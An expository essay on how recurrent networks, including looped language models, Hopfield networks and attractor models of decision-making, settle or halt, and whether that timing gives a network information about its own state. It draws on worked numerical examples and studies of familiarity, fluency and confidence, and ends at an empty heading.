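# Settling time and learned halting as a network's information about its own state

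## How a network settles or stops, and what access to that would be

Many neural networks apply the same weights repeatedly, using the activity produced in each round as the input to the next. Examples include Hopfield networks, which store memories, circuit models of how people and monkeys make decisions, and looped language models, which pass a text through the same block of layers several times before predicting the next word. Depending on the input, the activity may settle, or stop changing, after a few rounds, after dozens, or never. Some networks also have a halting unit, a small trained output that computes a probability of stopping from the activity after each round.

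The time a network takes to settle, or the output of its halting unit, often tracks how the computation is going, such as how hard the input is or how likely the answer is to be right. It is not obvious that having such a signal gives a network information about its own current state. That depends largely on what exactly has settled and on whether anything in the network responds to it.

### States, fixed points and attractors

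One update of the network is h(t+1) = F(h(t), x), where F is the update rule defined by the weights and x is the input, for instance a Sudoku puzzle. The input stays fixed throughout the run. The *state* h(t) is the vector of activities that F updates. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines a dynamical system as a set of variables and all the rules that determine how they change, and the state as the values of those variables at one moment. For a brain circuit this is an idealization, since models usually keep the firing rates and leave out the ion channels and chemistry. For an artificial network it can be exact, because h(t) and x determine every later state.

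A *fixed point* is a state that the update leaves unchanged, so that F(h, x) = h. An *attractor* is a fixed point or cycle toward which nearby states move. *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain* (Fakhoury, Turner and colleagues, 2025) also lists the continuous lines and rings of stable states that brain models use. Large trained networks show a mixture of behaviors. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) found that in the looped language model Huginn, the state converges for many tokens (words or pieces of words), while for others it traces an orbit or keeps moving in one direction.

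The *residual* is the size of the change between two successive states or outputs. *Settling time* is the number of updates until the state or the answer stops changing.

### A one-variable example

Let the state be a single number, and let the update halve it and add 1, so that h becomes 0.5h + 1. The fixed point is 2, because half of 2 plus 1 is 2 again. Starting from 0:

| Updates | State | Distance from 2 | Residual |
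|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 1.9375 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

Each update halves the distance to 2 because the slope of F is 0.5. The state never reaches 2 exactly, so a settling time always needs a tolerance. It takes 8 updates to come within 0.01 of the fixed point. If the update is instead 0.9h + 0.2, the fixed point is still 2, but each update removes only a tenth of the distance, and the same tolerance takes 51 updates. In general, with a slope a between −1 and 1, the distance after n updates is |a|ⁿ times the starting distance. The starting distance matters much less than the slope. With a slope of 0.5, starting a thousand times farther away adds only ten updates.

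The state behaves differently with other slopes. With −0.5h + 3, it overshoots 2 and approaches it from alternating sides (3, 1.5, 2.25). With −h + 4, it alternates between 0 and 4 forever. With 2h − 2, 2 is still a fixed point but not an attractor, because a state of 2.01 moves away to 2.02 and then 2.04.

If F is curved, the slope near the fixed point governs the last stretch of the approach. If the state has many components, a matrix of slopes, the Jacobian, takes the place of the single number, and the direction that shrinks most slowly usually sets the pace. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, define settling time as the first update after which the distance stays within the tolerance for good, which rules out a state that merely passes by. They prove that one slowly fading oscillation can impose its own rate on the rest of the state. When they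 removed such an oscillation from a trained puzzle solver near its solution, the state settled sooner and the decoded answer stayed the same. So a long settling time need not mean that the network was still working anything out. (It may mean that, though. Suppressing the oscillation earlier in the run, before the answer had stabilized, made the solver worse.)

In the table, the residual equals the distance still to go only because the slope is 0.5. With a slope of 0.9, the remaining distance is nine times the residual, so a slow network looks more settled than it is. At that slope, a rule that stops once the residual falls below 0.01 stops after 30 updates, at about 1.915.

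### Settled state, settled answer, right answer

A small residual means that the state has almost stopped moving, but the answer may still be wrong. Suppose we add an input x to the example, so that each update replaces h with 0.5h + x and h approaches 2x. If the task is to square x, the network is correct on the input 2, where it approaches 4, but wrong on the input 3, where it approaches 6 instead of 9. If both runs start from 0, the residual as a fraction of the state is identical at every update, so no rule based only on this fraction could distinguish the correct run from the wrong one.

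Trained networks can also settle on wrong answers. In *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined a puzzle solver in a state that decoded to a wrong answer, and found that one more update changed the state by about 2.4 parts in ten million. They also found correct answers in states that were still changing. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a fixed point as a sign that the reasoning is complete. This is true in the sense that further updates will add nothing, but the answer can still be wrong.

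The state and the answer can also settle at different times, because the answer is a function of the state that usually discards detail. If the answer in the first example is h rounded to the nearest whole number (with halves going up), it reaches 2 after two updates and stays there while h is still slowly changing. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, measured a gap of this kind in a small network that did modular arithmetic in at most six loops. A rule that stopped when the network gave one answer a high enough probability used 1.26 loops on average, with 100% accuracy. A rule that compared successive predictions used 2.32. A rule that stopped when the hidden state stopped changing used 5.80, so it saved almost no computation.

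A network's state can settle while its answer gets worse. Kolokolov (2026), in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, trained small language models to run each block of layers exactly twice and then ran them for up to six passes. The direction of the state vector changed less with each pass, with each change 0.6 to 0.8 times the size of the previous one. But the prediction loss, where lower is better, rose from 2.92 to 4.06 in one trained model and to 3.43 in another. The vector's length kept growing by about 9% per pass, so a residual that included length leveled off at 0.12 or above and never indicated settling. Direction is the better measure of settling because the layers that read the state discard its length, but neither measure showed that the predictions were getting worse.

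Kolokolov concludes that a stopping rule should monitor the output, or that training should vary the number of passes so that state and output settle together. The second remedy worked well. A model trained on two to four passes lost only 0.038 by the eighth. The first looks weaker on the same evidence, because the output, like the state, can settle on a bad answer. In the models trained on two passes, the change between successive predictions also shrank, from 0.085 at the second pass to 0.017 at the sixth.

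A language model has no single settling time. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) tracks each token of Huginn's input separately, with the convergence threshold set at a 2% relative change between updates. Later tokens in a text can converge before earlier ones.

### Stopping by a rule and stopping by a trained unit

The simplest way to use settling is to write a stopping rule outside the network. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) does this for the puzzle solver in which Park and Rusch later found the slow oscillation. After each update, a short procedure divides the largest change in any component of the state by the largest component, and ends the run if the result, called the residual, is below a tolerance (0.1 in the paper's comparisons with other models). If the residual has stopped improving for several updates, the procedure shortens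 the steps by mixing the new state with the old one. Mixing doesn't move the fixed points, and it can stop an oscillation. In the example that jumped between 0 and 4, an equal mix of the old and new states settles at 2 in one update.

A halting unit, by contrast, takes the state as input and returns a probability of stopping. It is often one linear layer followed by a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training determines what the unit tracks, with no explicit requirement that it measure the residual. It normally receives one state at a time, whereas a residual compares two. The present state and the input are enough in principle to determine the coming change, F(h, x) − h, but a single linear layer cannot compute F. The unit could therefore report on settling only if the state already carried something close to the residual in a form the layer could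 extract. A high output might equally reflect features typical of a finished answer or a count of the updates so far, and only experiments on the particular network can show which.

Both the trained halting unit and the residual rule make mistakes. Movahedi and colleagues tested networks on chains of permutations four times as long as those used in training. On one version of the task, a rival model scored 91.4% when it ran its full budget and 65.3% when its halting unit determined when to stop. Their own model scored 98.1% with the residual rule. On another version, the halting unit reduced the rival's accuracy only slightly but used far more computation than the residual rule. On hard Sudoku, Park and Rusch found that the residual rule stopped on a wrong answer 8.9% of the time. They redesigned the network so that certain rotations of its state could not affect the answer, and left those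 rotations out of the residual. Wrong stops fell to 0.1%, and 2% of the puzzles never triggered the rule.

### Four questions, and the observer's stopwatch

Settling times and halting signals from very different networks become comparable if one asks the same things of each:

1. What quantity varies?
2. What does it correlate with?
3. What part of the system reads it?
4. What does the reading change?

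In the solver that Movahedi and colleagues built, the relative residual of the hidden state takes longer to fall below the tolerance when the Sudoku has more empty cells. A short procedure around the network reads this residual, and the reading determines whether another update runs and how large a step it takes. In the one-variable example, we can also say what the residual is and what its settling time depends on, but nothing reads it or uses it to control the updates.

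The last two questions matter because a correlation can be real and still be available only to an outside observer. Suppose easy inputs settle in 8 updates and hard ones in 51. A researcher who counts the updates can sort the inputs by difficulty. The network cannot use the count this way, because its next state depends only on h(t) and x, neither of which contains it. If two runs on the same input start from different states and both settle at 2, they behave identically from then on, however long each took. For the count to make a difference, some part of the system would have to keep a trace of it or respond while the state was still changing, and that would have to change something else the system does.

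Probes are a harder case. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's states and that the network itself does not use. If a probe can predict from the state that the answer will be wrong, the state carries that information in the sense that a suitable mechanism could extract it. To find out whether the network contains such a mechanism, researchers need to alter the signal, hold the rest of the state as constant as possible, and see whether the network behaves differently.

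### Where the reader sits

Two families of theories of consciousness disagree about something close to the third question. On a *higher-order theory*, a mental state such as seeing red is conscious when the same mind has another, distinct state that represents it. On a *same-order theory*, the conscious state represents itself, or contains the part that represents it. A halting unit that takes h as input and feeds nothing back into the loop has roughly the higher-order layout. It is a *monitor*, a part distinct from the process it reads, whose output depends on how that process is going. If instead a few components of h tracked how the rest of h was settling, and F used them to produce the next state, the layout would be much nearer to the same-order one, because the tracking part would belong to the state it tracks. Neither layout is enough by itself, since both families require a representation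 of the state, and a number that ends a loop may be too simple to count as one. A residual rule in the surrounding program is even harder to classify, because it is not clear that the program and the network form a single system.

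## Recognising a familiar pattern by how a Hopfield network settles

A Hopfield network stores patterns as fixed points. If it starts from a damaged copy of a stored pattern, repeated updates usually repair the copy. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) presented the network as a content-addressable memory, which can retrieve a whole item from part of it. The abstract also lists familiarity recognition among the network's abilities. Recognising that something is familiar is easier than recalling it. For example, someone at a conference may find a colleague's face familiar but not remember where they met.

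The way the network settles carries information about whether a pattern is familiar, but most of this information is gone once the network has settled.

### The update and the weights

Each of the N units has an activity of +1 (firing) or −1 (silent), written sᵢ for unit i. To update a unit, we add up its input from the other units:

aᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼsⱼ, summed over all j other than i

The unit then becomes +1 if aᵢ is positive and −1 if it is negative. Hopfield's first version used activities of 0 and 1, but the arithmetic is simpler with ±1. Units update one at a time. The starting state is the pattern being tested, called the probe. Nothing preserves the probe once the units begin to change, whereas in a Sudoku solver the clues stay available throughout the run.

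The weights come from a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. If the stored patterns are x¹, x² and so on, then

wᵢⱼ = (1/N)(xᵢ¹xⱼ¹ + xᵢ²xⱼ² + …), with wᵢᵢ = 0

Each stored pattern adds 1/N to the weight between two units that agree in it and subtracts 1/N if they disagree. When the network is in one of its stored patterns, that pattern contributes (N − 1)/N times unit i's present activity to aᵢ, which pushes the unit to keep that activity. The other patterns add interference, which grows with their number. In Hopfield's simulations, a network could store about 0.15N patterns before recall errors became severe.

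### Why the energy falls

The energy of a state is

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, summed over all i and j that differ

This equals −½ Σ sᵢaᵢ, so the energy is low when most units already have the same sign as their input.

Suppose that unit i flips. The terms of E that contain sᵢ add up to −sᵢaᵢ, because each pair of units appears twice in the sum and the two weights are equal. The other units have not changed, so aᵢ stays the same, and the energy changes by −aᵢ times the change in sᵢ. A unit flips only if its sign differs from that of aᵢ, and it then moves by 2 in the direction of aᵢ, so each flip lowers the energy by 2|aᵢ|. The network therefore can't return to a state it has left. Since there are only 2ᴺ states, the flips must eventually stop, and the network is then at a fixed point.

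The proof assumes that the weights between two units are equal in both directions, no unit connects to itself, and units update one at a time. Hopfield also tried random weights that differed in the two directions, in networks of 30 units. Most runs still reached a stable state, after roughly four update attempts per unit, but a few ended in a simple cycle or wandered among neighboring states.

Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties like those of two-state neurons*, replaced the on-off units with smooth ones. Each unit has an internal level uᵢ and an output Vᵢ = g(uᵢ), where g is an S-shaped curve. Without outside input, the level follows

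Cᵢ duᵢ/dt = Σⱼ wᵢⱼVⱼ − uᵢ/Rᵢ

Here Cᵢ sets how sluggish the unit is and Rᵢ how slowly its level leaks away. The energy gains a second term for the leak:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼVᵢVⱼ + Σ (1/Rᵢ) ∫ g⁻¹(V) dV, with each integral running from 0 to Vᵢ

If we differentiate E with respect to time, each unit contributes −dVᵢ/dt times the right-hand side of the equation for its level, which equals Cᵢ duᵢ/dt. Since uᵢ = g⁻¹(Vᵢ), the speed of the level is the slope of g⁻¹ times the speed of the output. Therefore

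dE/dt = −Σ Cᵢ (g⁻¹)′(Vᵢ) (dVᵢ/dt)²

No term in this sum can be negative, so the energy never rises, and it stays level only when every unit has stopped. The rate of fall is a weighted sum of the units' squared speeds, so it is closely related to the residual, but the weights can differ greatly between units. If g is the hyperbolic tangent, (g⁻¹)′(V) is 1/(1 − V²), and a unit at 0.9 counts about five times as much as a unit at 0 moving equally fast.

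### Two probes in a network of eight units

Let eight units store the patterns (+,+,+,+,+,+,+,+) and (+,+,+,+,−,−,−,−). Units in the same half agree in both patterns, so the weight between them is 2/8, or 0.25. Units in different halves agree in one pattern and disagree in the other, so the weight between them is 0. The network therefore consists of two unconnected groups of four units.

The first probe is the first stored pattern with unit 1 flipped. The second is the alternating pattern (+,−,+,−,+,−,+,−), which matches each stored pattern at four of the eight units. We update the units in order from 1 to 8.

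| Update | Damaged first pattern | Energy | Alternating pattern | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | −1.5 | – | +1 |
| Unit 1 | flips to + | −3 | flips to − | +0.5 |
| Unit 2 | no change | −3 | no change | +0.5 |
| Unit 3 | no change | −3 | flips to − | −1 |
| Unit 4 | no change | −3 | no change | −1 |
| Unit 5 | no change | −3 | flips to − | −1.5 |
| Unit 6 | no change | −3 | no change | −1.5 |
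| Unit 7 | no change | −3 | flips to − | −3 |
| Unit 8 | no change | −3 | no change | −3 |

Each starting energy is −0.25 times the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs. In the damaged pattern, the first group's three agreeing and three disagreeing pairs cancel, and the second group has six agreeing pairs, so the energy is −0.25 × 6 = −1.5. In the alternating pattern, each group has two agreeing pairs and four disagreeing ones, a balance of −2 per group, so the energy is −0.25 × (−4) = +1. Each flip lowers the energy by twice the size of the unit's input. Unit 1 of the damaged pattern receives 0.75, so flipping it lowers the energy by 1.5. The four flips of the alternating pattern have inputs of size 0.25, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.75, and lower the energy by 4 in total.

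The damaged pattern settles into the first stored pattern. The alternating one settles with every unit at −1, which is the reverse of the first pattern. The reverse of a stored pattern is as stable as the pattern, because reversing every unit leaves all the products sᵢsⱼ unchanged. This network has only four fixed points, the two stored patterns and their reverses, and all four have energy −3. Once the network has settled, neither its energy nor its lack of movement shows which probe was novel. Larger networks have the same problem. When Hopfield started a network of 30 units with five stored patterns from random states, most of which resembled nothing the network had stored, about 85% of the runs still ended in one of the patterns or a reverse.

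The start and the path do distinguish the two probes, and the clearest difference exists before any unit has moved. In the damaged pattern, only unit 1 disagrees with its input. In the alternating pattern, all eight units do. (Only four of them go on to flip, because each flip changes the input to the others.)

Settling time is a less reliable sign of familiarity than starting energy or the number of flips. Counted in updates up to the last flip, it is 1 for the damaged familiar pattern and 7 for the novel alternating one. But if the damage is at unit 8 instead of unit 1, the only flip comes at update 8, so the familiar pattern settles later than the novel one, even though its starting energy is still −1.5 and it still takes only one flip. Counted in full passes through the network, settling time is 1 for all of these runs.

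Energy and flip counts fail in other cases. The pattern (−,−,−,−,+,+,+,+) is new to the network, but it is the second stored pattern with every sign reversed, so it starts at an energy of −3, causes no flips, and counts as familiar by every measure above. Puzzle solvers that settle on wrong answers have a similar problem.

### Recognition against a deadline

In Ruppin and Yeshurun's *An Attractor Neural Network Model of Recall and Recognition*, recall succeeds if the network reaches the stored pattern nearest to the probe, and recognition succeeds if it reaches any stable state within a fixed time. The time limit helps distinguish memories from other stable states because the others usually have higher energy and shallower surroundings, and the network takes longer to reach them.

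They also estimated how long a familiar probe should take to settle. They assumed that d of the n units start out wrong, that units are chosen for updating at random, and that a wrong unit flips as soon as it is chosen. When k wrong units remain, the chance of choosing one is k/n, so the next correction takes n/k updates on average. Adding these averages until only θ wrong units remain gives a total of about n ln(d/θ) updates. For 500 units, with 20 wrong at the start and 10 allowed at the end, the formula gives 347 updates. The simulated averages fell between 300 and 400.

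According to this formula, doubling the initial damage always adds the same number of updates, so settling time is a rather blunt measure of how badly a probe fits. It also depends on factors unrelated to the probe, such as how many patterns the network stores. Ruppin and Yeshurun gave a network of 500 units the same probes as it stored more and more patterns, and successful settling took longer and longer. They use this to explain why people recognize items from long lists less reliably. It also makes settling time harder to use as evidence, because a deadline that suits a network storing few patterns would reject familiar patterns in one storing many. The modelers also apply the deadline from outside the network.

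### How long the signal lasts

Cortes, Greve and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory*, compared the network's energy and its time derivative, which they call the slope, as signals that need no deadline. They credit Hopfield's 1982 paper with the idea of using the slope, and they knew of no one who had explored it since.

Their network had 1,000 units and 50 unrelated stored patterns. In each run, they started the network from either a stored pattern or a new one and updated every unit once per unit of time, in random order. Each update set a unit to +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2aᵢ/T)), where the temperature T sets the amount of noise. At T near 0 this is the ordinary Hopfield rule, and at very high T a unit becomes +1 about half the time, whatever its input.

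They define energy without the factor of one half and keep the self-connections, so their numbers are on a different scale from those in the table. With N units and M stored patterns, a stored pattern starts at an energy of about −(N + M) and a new one at about −M. For 1,000 units and 50 patterns, these are −1,050 and −50. The standard deviation is √(2M), or 10, so the gap when a pattern is presented is 100 standard deviations.

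This gap shrinks as the network settles. At low noise, a stored pattern starts near the bottom of its valley, so its energy hardly changes, while the energy of a new pattern falls. After 4 or 5 units of time the two energies are close. The slope starts near zero for a stored pattern and well below zero for a new one, but this difference fades just as fast, because both slopes approach zero as the network comes to rest. Both signals are therefore nearly gone by the time the network produces its answer.

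Cortes and colleagues connect this to the timing of human memory. Brain recordings link familiarity to a response about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a stimulus, and recollection, which includes the circumstances of the earlier encounter, to one at about 500 to 800 milliseconds. Familiarity also comes first in the model, because recollection requires the network to reach the attractor. But the model's durations are too imprecise to test it against the recordings. Cortes and colleagues estimate that one unit of model time is between 10 and 100 milliseconds, so five units could be anything from 50 to 500 milliseconds.

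### What noise does to the two signals

Noise has no effect on the energy signal at the moment a pattern is presented, because noise acts through the updates and none has happened yet.

More noise makes the slope of the energy a better signal at that first moment. With little noise, the slope is close to zero for a stored pattern and negative for a new one. With a lot of noise, random flips quickly destroy a stored pattern and its energy rises steeply, whereas a new pattern has no match with a stored one to lose, so the two slopes are further apart. A flat energy therefore indicates a stored pattern at low noise, but a steep rise does at high noise. Any mechanism that relied on the slope would need information about the noise level, or would have to be built for it.

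The advantage is also short-lived. One unit of time later, after each unit has updated once, both signals get worse as noise increases.

With little noise, energy is the stronger signal at this load. For 50 patterns and no noise, the formula that Cortes and colleagues derived for the slope gives a separation of about 18 standard deviations, compared with 100 for the energy. (The formula becomes unreliable at high temperatures, where the simulated slopes varied by different amounts than it predicts.) The two signals have almost the same capacity. If capacity is the number of patterns at which the separation falls to one standard deviation, the network can sort N²/2 patterns into old and new by energy, which is 500,000 for 1,000 units, and 96% as many by slope when there is no noise.

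For recall, the limit is closer to 140 patterns. It is so much lower because recall has to restore every unit, whereas a familiarity judgment needs one bit per pattern. A network loaded with half a million patterns could not settle into any of them as a memory, but the energy at presentation would still be informative. At such loads, the energy signals familiarity by measuring how well the probe fits the weights, not how close it is to an attractor. This initial energy can be calculated without running the network.

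Nothing in the network responds to either signal. Cortes and colleagues calculated both from the activities and the weights and used them to compare probes. A real mechanism could do the same fairly simply. Since the energy is −½ Σ sᵢaᵢ (apart from the change of scale), the mechanism would only need to multiply each unit's activity by its input and add up the results. To get the slope, it would also need to compare the energy at two moments.

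### Networks that use their own dynamics

Maciej Lewenstein and Andrzej Nowak built such a mechanism in 1989. Winkielman and Huber (2009), in *Dynamics and Evaluation*, describe it as a Hopfield network with a simple control mechanism that measures how the network behaves and adjusts it accordingly.

Two of the quantities it can measure are *volatility*, the share of units changing state at a given moment, and *coherence*, how far the signals reaching a unit from the others push it toward the same state. Near a stored pattern, few units change and the incoming signals mostly agree. Far from any stored pattern, many units change and the signals conflict. In the eight-unit network, units 5 to 8 in the damaged first pattern each receive three signals that all push toward +, giving a total input of 0.75. In the alternating pattern, every unit receives two signals pushing one way and one pushing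 the other, so its total input is only 0.25 or −0.25.

According to Winkielman and Huber, the mechanism can estimate familiarity before the network settles, from how often just 10% of the units change during the first time step. This avoids the problem that Cortes and colleagues later described, because the signal is still strong at that point.

The reading then controls the level of noise. If the pattern seems unknown, the mechanism raises the noise, which keeps the network from settling into a memory that the pattern only vaguely resembles. In the network that Cortes and colleagues studied, no stored pattern remains stable once the noise level T exceeds 1. The alternating pattern ends as the reverse of the first memory without such a control, but enough noise would keep the units changing, so no false memory would form.

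In 1995 Michal Zochowski, Lewenstein and Nowak used the same kind of early reading to control learning. Their network quickly classifies a pattern as familiar or unfamiliar, then continues with recognition if it is familiar and starts learning it if it isn't. A mistake here has more lasting consequences. The first pattern with unit 1 flipped might be a damaged copy of an old item or a new item that happens to be similar, and in both cases one unit out of eight disagrees with its input. If the control mechanism treats a new item as familiar, the network will repair the pattern and never learn the item.

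In both designs, then, the control mechanism computes the signal from the activity of the units, and its output changes what the same network does next. This is more than a researcher's measurement. But the designers chose what to measure and what the measurement should control, and the mechanism sits beside the units whose activity it reads. It also produces only a rough overall verdict. (Winkielman and Huber do mention a refinement in which checking coherence locally reveals which part of a pattern is new.)

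Nowak and colleagues later applied the idea to people, who tend to like things they have seen before even when they don't recognize them. In one experiment that Winkielman and Huber describe, participants saw polygons 50 times, for between 2 and 48 milliseconds each time. They preferred the repeated polygons even at 2 and 8 milliseconds, where their recognition was at chance. Recognition rose to about 90% at 48 milliseconds. Drogosz and Nowak reproduced this pattern with an attractor network. In their simulation, liking depended on the estimated share of units that changed in the first time step, and recognition depended on the network stabilizing, which took about six steps. Winkielman and Nowak (2005), in *Dynamics of cognition-emotion interface*, also explain both familiarity and liking by quick monitoring of coherence. The simulation shows that an early signal could produce these results,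 but it isn't evidence that people have a monitor of this kind, because Drogosz and Nowak had to assume the link between that signal and liking.

### Making a new word seem old

If people use the ease or speed of processing as a sign that they have met something before, making a new item easier to process should be able to mislead them. Psychologists call this ease *fluency*. Larry Jacoby and Kevin Whitehouse tested the idea in 1989. Participants studied a list of words and then judged whether each test word had been on it. Just before some test words, the same word flashed up too briefly for participants to notice. This preview, or prime, made them more likely to call the word old, even when it had not been on the list. When the prime was shown long enough to see clearly, it made them less likely to call the word old.

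Jacoby and Whitehouse explained the reversal as a strategy in which people who notice the prime realize it might be why the word feels familiar, and correct for it. In *Effects of Repetition Priming on Recognition Memory* (2008), Huber, Clark and colleagues proposed that much of the reversal could happen automatically. In their model, a short prime leaves some activity behind, which makes the word easier to process when it appears again. A long prime causes *habituation*, a weakening of the response after prolonged activity, which makes the word harder to process than it would be without a prime.

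Their five experiments made it hard for participants to benefit from a strategy. On each test trial, participants saw two words and chose the one that had been on the study list. This format removes any general tendency to answer "old". The prime matched the studied word, the other word or neither. The researchers told participants that the prime was no guide to the answer and gave them feedback after every trial.

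In the first experiment, 24 students saw primes for 100 or 1,000 milliseconds. After short primes, they were more accurate when the prime matched the studied word than when it matched the other word, so they were favoring the word they had just seen. After long primes, this preference disappeared. The second experiment, with 32 students, tested whether short primes worked only because people missed them. On some trials, participants had to identify the prime instead of the studied word, and they were right 96% of the time. The short primes still shifted their memory judgments in the same way, so people can be well aware of a prime and still mistake its effect for a memory.

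In the third experiment, 31 students studied pairs of words for an average of about three seconds per pair, compared with less than one second per word in the earlier experiments. Short primes now had no effect. Long primes, which stayed on the screen while participants decided whether the word could be a verb, made them less likely to choose the primed word if it was the studied one. The model predicted this reversal, because a stronger memory responds faster and therefore habituates faster. It also correctly predicted that a long prime would reduce accuracy more when it matched the studied word than it would improve accuracy when it matched the other word. This is fairly good evidence for habituation, though the third experiment also used much longer lists than the earlier ones.

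After each choice in the third, fourth and fifth experiments, participants tried to recall the word that had been paired with the studied one. Priming had a detectable effect on recognition only when this recall failed. Successful recall suggests that participants remembered the actual episode. The fifth experiment found both a preference for the primed word after short primes and a preference against it after long ones.

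Huber and colleagues argue that the reversal doesn't require people to correct for a prime on purpose, though they don't deny that people sometimes do. The simulation supports this argument to the extent that it used the same settings for short and long primes and changed only how long the network received them as input.

### Speed as a cue

These experiments show that changing how someone processes a word now can change their judgment about whether they saw it earlier. It is harder to establish whether people base that judgment on speed itself. The experiments measured people's choices, not how quickly they processed each test word. The model defines fluency as the time a word takes to reach its peak activity, and its perceptual decisions depend on how quickly words become active. But in the layer that Huber and colleagues added for memory judgments, decisions depend on how strongly the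 layer responds. Speed and strength tend to rise and fall together in this sort of network, and the priming results do not separate them.

More direct evidence on speed comes from an experiment with pictures that Winkielman and Huber report. Participants saw the outline of an object too briefly to notice it, and then a picture. When the outline matched the picture, one group recognized the object faster and another group liked the picture more. This confirms that a matching prime can speed up recognition, but the judgment in question was liking. (People and monkeys may also use the time a decision takes as evidence about whether it was right, which involves other models and experiments.)

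Such a cue can mislead. Suppose the eight-unit network has just held the alternating pattern, and each unit keeps a leftover input of 0.5 toward the activity it had then. If the pattern appears again, the other units give each unit an input of 0.25 against its present activity, but the leftover input outweighs it, so no unit flips. A monitor that counted flips would class the pattern as old. But the weights have not changed, and the energy calculated from them is still +1. The network held the pattern a moment ago but never stored it, much as participants have seen the prime but not studied the word.

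People probably face a similar confusion, because a single feeling of ease has many causes. Reber, Fazendeiro and Winkielman (2002), in *Processing Fluency as the Source of Experiences*, found that differences in speed at separate stages of perception can combine into one impression of ease. People cannot tell from that impression which stage was fast, or why.

People therefore have to interpret fluency. Gardette, Delhaye and Bastin, in *The multiple dimensions of familiarity*, review the theory that fluency feels like familiarity only if a person treats it as relevant to memory and attributes it to the past. Someone who notices that a word is printed unusually clearly may attribute the ease of reading to the print and disregard it. Expectations also matter, because on this theory the difference between expected and actual fluency makes something feel familiar, and people expect a common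 word to be easy to process. Similarly, Winkielman and Huber argue that a fixed threshold for fluency works in a network when all the patterns are alike, but that once patterns differ widely in how strongly they drive the units, the network has to compare the signal with the value expected for that particular pattern. Without a way to make this comparison, none of the self-control mechanisms described above would be reliable in such conditions.

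The correction often fails when the real cause is hidden. Gardette and colleagues describe experiments in which a smiling face, shown too briefly to notice, made the next face seem familiar. In other experiments, people were more likely to say they had seen a face before if it appeared while their heart was contracting. The feeling can also persist after the correction, as in déjà vu, when a person feels that a place is familiar while knowing that the familiarity is false.

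## Decision time and confidence in people, monkeys and attractor models

People are usually less confident in decisions that took them longer, but they may not be using the time as a clue. Hard problems make people slower, less accurate and less confident, so confidence could fall as decision time rises even if time had no effect on it. To separate the effect of time from that of difficulty, researchers need to slow a decision without making it less accurate. They also need a model of what remains in the brain at the end of a slow decision, because something other than time might be lowering confidence.

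### How two populations settle on a choice

Suppose a person has to judge whether a cloud of dots is drifting up or down. In the usual attractor model, one population of neurons represents "up" and another represents "down". Neurons excite others in their own population, and the two populations inhibit each other. Both receive input from the dots, but the one the evidence favors receives more. Rolls and Deco point out in *The Noisy Brain* (2010) that this is essentially a memory network with competing retrieval cues. Each answer is an attractor, as each stored pattern is in a Hopfield network, but in the decision model the evidence keeps arriving while the network settles.

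Berlemont, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Nonlinear neural network dynamics accounts for human confidence*, use a version with one variable per population. Sᵢ is the share of population i's slow excitatory channels that are open, and it follows

dSᵢ/dt = −Sᵢ/τ + (1 − Sᵢ) γ f(Iᵢ)

The first term makes Sᵢ decay, with a time constant τ of 100 milliseconds. The second makes it grow with the population's firing rate, f(Iᵢ), which depends on its total input Iᵢ. (γ is a constant.) The input to population 1, in nanoamperes, is

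I₁ = 0.2609 S₁ − 0.0497 S₂ + stimulus + noise

and the input to population 2 has the same form. The stimulus term is J(1 + c) for the population that the evidence favors and J(1 − c) for the other, where c is the strength of the evidence. The network reaches a decision when either firing rate first crosses a threshold. Settling time in this model therefore means the time until the answer is fixed. The state is still moving toward the attractor at that point.

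A simpler equation shows why weak evidence makes this slow. Let x be the difference in activity between the two populations. While they are about equally active, excitation and inhibition amplify any difference, so that roughly

dx/dt = λx + e

where e is the difference in evidence. Starting from x = 0, the difference reaches a threshold z after a time of (1/λ) ln(1 + λz/e). If λ is 5 per second and z is 1, this takes 0.25 seconds for e = 2, 0.48 seconds for e = 0.5 and 0.92 seconds for e = 0.05. With no evidence and no noise, x would stay at 0 forever, because the balanced state is then a fixed point that repels, like 2 under the update 2h − 2.

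Noise ends the deadlock, but it also causes errors. When e is small, random fluctuations can easily outweigh it and send the network to the wrong attractor. If the evidence is equal, each population wins half the time. *Brain mechanisms for perceptual and reward related decision making* (Deco, Rolls and colleagues, 2013) also describes a regime in which the balanced state is stable, so the network stays undecided until a large enough fluctuation pushes it out.

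The main alternative is the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence adds up until the total reaches an upper or lower bound. Deco and colleagues note that behavior and average firing rates hardly distinguish the two kinds of model. One exception is Huk and Shadlen's finding that brief pulses of motion added to the dots affected monkeys' choices less when they came later. An attractor network shows this pattern because its state becomes harder to change as one population pulls ahead, but a drift-diffusion model can show it too if its bounds move closer together over time.

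### Why a late decision is more likely to be wrong

In the simplest drift-diffusion model, a decision ends when the total evidence reaches a fixed bound, so the total is the same whether the decision comes early or late. If every stimulus were equally strong, decision time would therefore carry no information about accuracy.

Decision time becomes informative about accuracy when difficulty varies. Suppose half the trials are easy, with 95% accuracy, and half are hard, with 55%. If easy trials are nine times as likely as hard ones to end within half a second, a decision made that quickly has a 91% chance of being right (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 55%). If hard trials are nine times as likely to last more than two seconds, a decision that takes that long has a 59% chance. Someone who had learned how time relates to accuracy could use the time a single decision took to estimate its chance of being right,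 without knowing how strong the evidence was.

### Adding time without changing accuracy

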